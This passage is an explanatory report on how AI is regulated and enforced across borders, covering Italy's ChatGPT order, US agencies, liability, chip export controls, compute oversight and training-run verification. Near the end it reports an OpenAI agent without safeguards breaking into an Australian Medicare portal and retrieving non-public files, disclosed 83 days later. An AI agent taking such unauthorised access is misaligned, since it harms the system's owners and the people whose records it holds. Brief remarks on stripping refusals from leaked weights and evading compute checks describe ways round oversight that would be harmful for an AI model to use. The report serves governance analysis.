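The most obvious problem was gaps in coverage. Finance and pharmaceuticals had strong regulators, but nobody comprehensively supervised recruitment and employment, even inside regulated industries. Schools and the police answered to an uneven mixture of bodies. Much of central government's work, such as paying benefits or looking for tax fraud, had no direct regulator, and neither did most of retail. In these areas people would have to rely on general laws, mainly data protection and equality law.

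The institute commissioned the law firm AWO to work through three cases. In one, a lender uses AI to analyse a mortgage applicant's biometric data. The applicant would struggle to discover that the system had treated them unfairly, because its logic is opaque. But the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers and might well intervene, and a free ombudsman could settle the complaint without the applicant needing a lawyer.

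A worker whose shifts are set by AI would have much less protection. The data protection and equality regulators would be unlikely to prevent the harm, since both have limited information and resources. Worse working conditions might not break any law, and the worker would need to bring a civil claim for breach of data protection law, which AWO considered impractical. In the last case, the benefits department uses a chatbot to advise claimants. AWO thought a regulator was very unlikely to prevent harm, because only the data protection regulator could act and the government's guidance on AI is not binding.

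These cases are hypothetical, and AWO was judging how regulators would probably behave. Still, the comparison shows that the same kind of mistake could be easy to correct in a bank and almost impossible in a warehouse. Protection would depend on where Parliament had already created a strong regulator, which has little to do with where AI is risky.

The plan also relied on data protection law while the government was trying to loosen it. A bill then before Parliament would have lifted the ban on many significant decisions made by computer alone, provided that people could contest them. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change, keeping the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data such as health records.

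The Ada Lovelace Institute expected the first version of the framework in mid-2024, by which time companies would already have built the new models into everyday products. Its 18 recommendations included a legal duty to take account of the principles, much more money for regulators, an AI ombudsman, and compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models. Compulsory reporting matters most for frontier AI, because a regulator that oversees only banks or hospitals cannot learn much about a model they rent from a developer in California.

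### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have revealed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the fault in the press.

Ten days later its president signed an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings. OpenAI had not told people how it was using their data. It had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but it did not check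 their age.

The order told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while the investigation continued, and gave it 20 days to explain itself. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. It told the Garante on 3 April that it was willing to meet, and the two sides spoke by video two days later, according to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the order that set out how the service could return. That order had nine conditions, and the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's final decision in the case, records how OpenAI responded to each:

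| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data in training, including to people who do not use ChatGPT | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| Let non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Provided an online form |
| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
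| Show the privacy notice before sign-up | 30 April | Added links to the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
| Base training on users' data on consent or "legitimate interest", not on a contract | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users object to training on their data | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Refused under-13s and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent |
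| Plan a system to verify ages | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| Run a public information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview and notices without agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the urgent order (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). Some of the changes also applied outside Italy, since OpenAI offered users across the EU the form for objecting to the use of their data in training.

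The quick fixes were mostly notices and forms. A child could pass the new age check by typing a false date of birth. OpenAI could not reliably correct what ChatGPT said about a person, because a model stores no separate, editable record of each person. "Legitimate interest" lets a company use data without asking permission if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Garante allowed OpenAI to choose this basis but kept the right to decide later whether it was valid.

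The conditions that took longer led to arguments. The Garante objected to the information campaign three days after OpenAI reported it, because OpenAI had not cleared it with the authority. OpenAI then proposed messages on radio and television. In June the Garante said the plans fell below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

### The fine and the appeal

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November. It fined the company €15 million for training without a legal basis, for poor privacy information, for the missing age checks, for failing to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, and for the earlier disputed campaign. It also ordered a new six-month information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first for generative AI under the GDPR.

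OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the urgent order.

The reason was a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante's charges, the Irish regulator confirmed that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary now counted as its base.

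The Garante had divided the case, sending Ireland the evidence on violations that might still be continuing and keeping the part about violations it considered finished before February. The judge found no legal basis for this division. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first one has already made a final decision. The opinion says such questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, which the judge took to mean that the rule could also cover finished ones. Otherwise a court would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which regulator had authority over them.

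The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it neither confirmed nor rejected the finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT unlawfully.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that the judgment may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI for what it did at the launch. The Irish regulator's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist at the time. The court said that Italy's case should have gone to Ireland but did not explain how Ireland could decide it. The scholars suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. Their objection is convincing, because on the Rome court's reading a company under investigation could end every other country's case against it by opening an Irish office. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not yet seen the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal.

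The Italian case is much stronger evidence that urgent powers work than that fines do. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026. The Irish regulator also changed companies' behavior without a fine. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts for almost a year after talks with the regulator. X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot Grok after the regulator took it to court.

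OpenAI moved quickly in April 2023 because it was losing the Italian market and could restore the service only by satisfying the Garante. The Garante's power would be much less effective against a model whose weights people had already downloaded. It also covers only personal data, so the Garante could ask whether OpenAI was allowed to train on an Italian's blog but not whether GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon.

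### The American agencies' joint statement

On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, four American agencies issued a joint statement on discrimination and bias in automated systems. Each one explained how its existing powers already applied:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces credit law, under which a lender must give specific reasons for refusing a loan even if an algorithm made the decision.
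- The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division enforces laws against discrimination, including in housing, and had told a court that they cover software for screening tenants.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deals with discrimination at work, including in AI tools that select or monitor staff.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices.

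According to the statement, a system can become discriminatory because its training data is unrepresentative or reflects past prejudice, because its workings are too opaque for anyone to check, or because its designers misunderstand how people will use it. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, summed up the position as "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

The agencies created no new duties in their 2023 statement. They warned how they would use their existing powers, and later officials could change course. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a practice harms one group more than another without anyone intending it. Biased software usually causes harm this way. The civil rights statutes stayed in force, and people can still sue under several of them, but the order removed one of the main enforcement threats behind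 the statement.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI

The FTC began the most important American investigation of a frontier developer in 2023. On 13 July the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the commission had sent to OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know whether the company had handled data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its unfair or deceptive practices had harmed people, including their reputations.

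The Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI about the March fault that had alarmed the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and about complaints that ChatGPT made false and damaging statements about real people. It also asked where OpenAI got its training data, how the company tested models before release, and what it did when models invented facts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would cooperate and was confident that it followed the law.

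Such a demand works like a subpoena. The company has to answer, and the FTC can go to court if it refuses, but the company can keep selling its product in the meantime. The Garante obtained changes to ChatGPT within a month, whereas the FTC has announced no charges against OpenAI from its inquiry. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the commission to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

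### When a broken promise is deception

The FTC's power over deception could give legal force to the voluntary commitments of 2023, which carry no penalty of their own. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under its long-standing policy, the commission must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

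Suppose Kestrel's developer tells business customers that independent experts test every model before release, then releases Kestrel without any outside test. The FTC would have a good case, even though no law requires outside testing, because the statement is specific and false, and a hospital might well have bought a different model if it had known. If the developer had said only that it "takes safety seriously", the FTC would have no definite claim to disprove.

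The FTC built most of its privacy work on this method because the United States has no general privacy law. Companies published privacy policies, and the FTC brought cases against those that broke them. Facebook settled such charges in 2011 and promised to change its practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company violates the resulting order, which often lasts 20 years.

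The FTC has used the same law against companies that build AI. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after promising to delete them. It had to delete the photos and the models trained on them, which can hurt a developer more than a fine. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but a test on general text found it was 53% accurate. Neither company trains frontier models, and the FTC has no publicly known deception case against a frontier developer for breaking a safety commitment.

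Such a case would be harder to win than one about privacy. A safety promise made to the White House may never have influenced a customer's choice, and the people a dangerous model would hurt most may not be customers. A company can also protect itself by promising less. The California and New York laws improve on Section 5 here because they require large developers to publish a safety framework.

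### Liability for harm

Liability law lets injured people sue on their own behalf, rather than rely on regulators acting for the public. It needs no AI agency and can apply to harms that nobody foresaw. But someone harmed by an AI system may have to prove what the developer did wrong and that this caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's computers.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The company could then have tried to prove otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of EU governments and the European Parliament agreeing on the text, and it did so later that year.

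The EU passed a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim will have to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technical evidence is too complex. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not cover discrimination, so an applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool will have to rely on other laws.

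American courts are working out the same questions case by case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and accepted that its app could count as a product for some of her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the point. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that falsely linked him to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors.

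Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. A company facing a claim for one death may change its product, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Governments therefore also need rules that apply before release for the most extreme risks.

### Britain's promised AI bill

In February 2024, less than a year after the white paper, the UK Government published its response to the consultation. It kept the five principles non-binding, offered regulators £10 million to improve their skills and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI. It had also begun to recognise that rules for particular uses would not be enough, and accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules.

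Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, mentioned such legislation later that month but named no bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the legislation would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the state testing institute more independent of ministers.

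The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. A short bill on testing frontier models would have had far fewer opponents than one that included copyright, because musicians, publishers and AI companies were already fighting over whether developers could train on creative work without permission.

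In November 2023, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill to create an AI authority. It lapsed at the election, and he introduced it again in March 2025. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and his has not had it.

In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). He hopes to reach that agreement through a proposed "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At the start of December 2026, there was still no AI bill before Parliament, and a developer could legally refuse to let British officials test its model.

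## Why rules are hard to enforce across borders

Even if Britain had its own AI law, it would struggle to enforce it against a developer with no staff, computers or customers there. Police and regulators can normally use force only on their own territory. Many laws nevertheless apply to companies or conduct abroad, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. Parliament can easily pass such a law, but to collect a fine or seize a document in another country, Britain needs either that country's help or control over something the company wants.

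### One model in three countries

Suppose a developer trains a model called Osprey with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its offices are in one country (the home country), but it rents 10,000 chips in another (the host country), where electricity is cheap. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second without a break, training takes about 231 days. The developer then publishes the weights. In a third country, someone downloads them, modifies the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uses it to break into a hospital's computers and hold the records for ransom.

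| Step | Who has jurisdiction | Who has the evidence | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The host country over the data centre, the home country over the developer | The cloud company has the bills; the developer has the data and test results | The host country can cut off the chips; the home country can order the developer to stop |
| Release | The home country, and any country whose law covers models offered there | The developer and the websites that host the weights | The home country can punish the developer, but nobody can recall the weights |
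| Attack | The hospital's country | The hospital has its logs; the developer still has the test results | Local police can arrest the man but not search the developer's offices |

The police in the hospital's country have the clearest case, but only against the man. To learn whether the developer had tested Osprey for hacking, they would usually have to send a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which officials in the developer's home country would carry out under their own law. That can take months, and many treaties let a country refuse if the conduct is not a crime there, as is the case in most countries for releasing a badly tested model.

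The home country's AI law may not cover Osprey. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define which models or systems their rules cover, and 15 of those use a written description or the kind of content produced. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical threshold. The rules cover similar subjects in similar terms, so the gap could be narrowed. But a regulator that asks a foreign counterpart for help cannot assume that the counterpart has any power over the same model.

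### Access to the market

A government can decide whether a foreign company may do business with its citizens, even if it cannot act against the company directly. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are, including those who give a model away as part of a business. It also covers AI systems abroad if their output is used in the EU. The developer of a model as large as Osprey would have to appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there, so that officials have someone to contact.

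China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, almost a year before the AI Act. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. China already blocks many foreign websites, so it can enforce the rules against foreign services without collecting fines.

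Both laws apply based on where the customer is. The Chinese measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could train Osprey only for export without being subject to them, though other Chinese laws might apply. Neither law protects the hospital's country, which would need to pass a similar law of its own.

Some companies have responded by launching products late in certain markets or not at all. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU. In June the Irish data protection regulator complained that Google had given it too little information, and in July Google launched Bard in the EU with extra privacy controls. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming image-handling models in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, by which it mainly meant data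 protection law. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and Apple turned to the Chinese company Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold there.

Bard's delay was a modest success for the regulator, since Google wanted European users enough to make changes. Meta's response is harder to deal with because its licence for the models excluded Europeans, but anyone in Europe could still find a copy. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly close this gap. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a European company that builds the model into a product takes on the developer's duties. Officials can then enforce the rules against that company, though it cannot go back and run the tests that should have been done during training.

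Fines work badly against a company with no assets in Europe. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview denied that EU law applied to it, and the campaign group noyb complained in 2025 that the company was ignoring the authorities. Osprey's developer gives its model away and earns its money elsewhere, so it could ignore them too.

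### Control of chips

Osprey's developer can operate without European customers, but it still needs chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for frontier training, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. This gives the United States leverage over data centres in countries where it has no other authority.

The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and closed a large gap in the rules on 17 October 2023. Both versions are based on a chip's "total processing performance", which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The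 2023 rule dropped the connection speed test. An H800 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 and needs a licence. A second limit covered smaller chips with high performance for their area, because buyers could otherwise use more of them.

The American export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which include nearly all advanced chips. The 2023 version also required licences for exports to more than 40 additional countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In December 2025, however, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, which scores as high as the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

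Chip smuggling was already a known weakness in 2023. Tim Fist pointed to it in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Two years later, he and Erich Grunewald estimated in another CNAS report that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. Court cases give a firmer minimum. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, half of what Osprey needed.

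### Checking who rents the computers

A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them without moving them across a border, and American export rules did not cover renting in 2023. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers check the identity of large customers, much as banks do when people open accounts.

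The checks would start at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. The provider already has billing records of how much compute each customer has used, so nobody would have to look at the customer's code or data. One chip at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ is about 5.6 million chip-hours. Osprey would take ten times as many. The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would have to identify the customer before it crossed the threshold. It would check the company's registration, its directors and anyone who owned 25% or more of it, compare the names with government lists, and report high-risk customers. If Osprey's developer refused to answer, the provider would end its access.

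Egan and Heim saw customer checks by cloud companies as a more precise tool than a ban on selling chips. A seller cannot recover a chip or control how it is used once it has left the country, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would push them towards other suppliers and speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Their argument holds as long as American companies have most of the market, since a customer with an equally good supplier elsewhere will switch to avoid the checks.

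Customers can avoid such checks by splitting their orders. When the United States made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, people split their money into smaller amounts. Osprey's developer could set up 20 shell companies, each renting 2.8 million chip-hours, half the threshold, from a different provider. This would be harder than splitting a bank deposit, because chips that train one model have to exchange data very quickly, so developers want them in one place. Orders of this size also usually go through a sales team. To catch any split orders that still got through, providers would have to compare customers, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to explain how providers could do so without breaking antitrust law.

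Banks' compliance with their reporting duty was also low from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A cloud scheme would need a similar penalty early on.

If an American company owns a data centre abroad, Washington can give it orders. If a local company owns it, only the host government can, and that government may value the business more than checks on customers. Egan and Heim estimated that about a quarter of the world's data centres were in Europe, and wanted partner countries to adopt matching rules, with a threat to withhold chips as a last resort. But the United States has not put its own rules in place. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, as Biden's executive order required, but had not issued a final rule when he left office.

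### Weights that nobody can recall

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its weights began to leak on 3 March, when someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads a file can pass pieces of it to others. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about three hours. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could do nothing about those on people's own computers. In June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley demanded an explanation from Mark Zuckerberg, who was within US jurisdiction, but the people with the files were all over the world.

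Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove the developer's safeguards by training the model a little further until it stops refusing. After Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day, according to Paul Scharre in the CNAS commentary. So when the hospital's country complains about Osprey, the home country can fine the developer and close its download page, but the next attacker can still use a copy.

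A government can try to stop the weights from leaving the country. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even in force, the rule would have required a licence to send Osprey's weights to a foreign company, but not to use them once the developer had published them.

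This problem has grown since 2023, when the best-known open-weight models were Meta's and lagged well behind GPT-4. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and only some months behind the best American ones. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot had chosen to remove material on cyberattacks from the training data, which no American or European official could have ordered it to do. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

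### Shavit's method for verifying a training run

Since nobody can undo a release, other governments would have to learn about Osprey while it was still in training, and without trusting the developer or the host country. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, describes a three-part method by which they might do this.

Each chip would run built-in software that takes snapshots of the piece of the model in its memory at random moments. The chip would keep only a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights.

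The developer would keep a transcript of the training run: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights at intervals. When inspectors found a fingerprint on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the training run that created it. The inspectors would then repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that they got nearly the same weights. They would do this on neutral computers with no outside connection, so they could confirm how much compute or what kind of data the developer had used without seeing its secrets.

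Governments would also need a register of every advanced chip and its owner, so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors did not know about. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, and Shavit thought governments could count the chips as they were made.

Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If the chance that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence is q, the chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. To catch a violation with probability p, they therefore need

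n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose the host country has 100,000 chips and an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Osprey uses 10,000 of them, or 10%. Snapshots from the first half of its training can't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped at the limit. The second half takes about 116 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it takes at least one in a month is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. So q is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. For a 90% chance of catching Osprey, the inspectors need to examine 24 chips, about six a month.

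If inspectors do not know which country to look in and have to sample from 10 million chips worldwide, q falls to 0.00095 and they need to sample about 2,400 chips, which is still feasible. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had more inspectors than that in 2021, with 280.

These figures hold only if the rest of the system works, and in 2023 important parts of it did not exist. Nobody had proved that a developer could not forge a convincing transcript. Chips that train AI can also be used to model the climate, and the software could not reliably distinguish these uses, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features were already in use. Shavit acknowledged these gaps and presented the design as a list of problems to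 solve.

If the host country refuses to let inspectors in, the refusal may alert other governments, but it does not stop Osprey. Shavit compared it to a company refusing to open its books to an auditor, which is itself a sign of guilt. The other governments could stop selling chips to the host country, which would hurt a small country within a year or two as its old chips fell behind. China, however, makes its own AI chips, and nobody could count those without Chinese consent. The method is therefore best suited to two rivals who both want a limit but do not trust each other, and does little to restrain a government that never wanted one.

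Since then, research has improved the technical tools for verification more than the politics. Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A model briefly performs unusually well on data it has just been trained on, and they used this to test whether a training transcript lists the right data in the right order. Their checks caught every forgery method then known in the research literature, but new methods might evade them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six overlapping layers of verification, so that an evader would have to defeat several at once. These include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They also warned that developers had yet to build or properly test many of these tools.

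Research on training models across distant computers also helps developers who want to evade the rules. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. Assuming six operations per parameter for each token, training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1/3,000 of Osprey's total. Frontier developers still want their chips close together, but if they begin to spread them out, inspectors will have many more sites to check.

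### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization designed to give reluctant governments a reason to join. The organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether they had adopted and enforced them. Members would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export AI chips there. Civil aviation works similarly. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can keep their airlines out if they do not.

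A certified country might have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres could not serve unlicensed companies. If Osprey's host country were certified, its cloud company would have to refuse to serve the developer until the developer had a licence. The host country would then help enforce rules that the home country might have neglected.

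International agreements often fail because each member would rather leave punishing violators to the others. Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an outsider could lose its own certificate. They acknowledged that if one of a few key markets left the agreement, other countries might decide that access to that market was worth more to them than the agreement, and the scheme could collapse.

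National regulators would continue to inspect their own countries' companies, because neither the United States nor China would let foreign inspectors study its developers' methods. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

The scheme looks strong against a small host country that wanted to attract developers by asking no questions, because the country would lose its supply of chips and its customers abroad, which are the reasons to build a data centre. It is much weaker against a large country with its own chips, developers and home market, or if the United States stays out. The import ban would also be very hard to apply, because a customs officer can see which country a car came from but not which model helped to write its software. Osprey's weights would not pass through customs at all. Trager and colleagues recognised that software is harder to control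 than goods, and hoped that export controls would evolve to deal with it.

They argued that the bans would be legal under world trade rules, which allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security. A country would have to show that its ban contributed to one of those aims and that no milder measure was reasonably available. International standards would help it show this. But the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, so a country that lost such a case could leave it unresolved by appealing.

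The precedents are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. The share of countries in compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This figure measures laws and procedures, and nobody knows whether money laundering fell. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose several thousandfold, but aircraft also improved greatly.

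In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) dropped the ban on products but kept the one on chips. Under this plan, only countries with a certified regulatory system, monitored by an international inspectorate, could import the most advanced chips. This is more practical because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods for nuclear technology. Belfield assumed that better models would keep needing more compute, and acknowledged that much better algorithms or training spread over many sites would undermine the plan. No group of countries has adopted either scheme.

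### Australia and an American company's agent

In 2026 the Australian government had to deal with harm from an AI model in another country. *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (Moon, 2026) reports that outside researchers found cases involving OpenAI beyond the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. In the best-documented of these cases, on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

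Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows what happened next through almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI caused most of the delay, though Australian officials were also slow.

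Australia clearly had jurisdiction because the portal was its own, but most of the evidence was in the United States. OpenAI found the incident by searching billions of test and training runs, which no Australian agency could have done. Services Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI knew the agent's instructions and why it had no safeguards. Hall described the files as government health care records in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, while OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign of access to patients' records or personal information. Australia largely depends on OpenAI's word for what the agent did with the files afterwards.

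OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. If it had refused, Australia would have needed the American government's help, as the hospital's country would with Osprey's developer. California's law probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt. The European Commission, which was looking into the other incidents, could at least send formal requests.

Criminal law is hard to apply to this case. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for a prosecution. To prove Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access, a prosecutor must show that someone meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. The agent is not a person, and its developers apparently did not know what it was doing. The title of a commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, describes this difficulty as *Hostile acts without intent*.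 Australian law lets a court attribute fault to a company whose culture tolerated lawbreaking, but proving this would require internal records, which are also in the United States.

Publicity was the Australian government's remaining way to put pressure on OpenAI. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now plans an AI safety law for 2027. A duty to report within days would have helped here, because OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before disclosing it and has a reason to comply, since it wants to keep its Australian customers. The duty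 would not help with a developer that has no customers in Australia.

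## Proposals for international institutions

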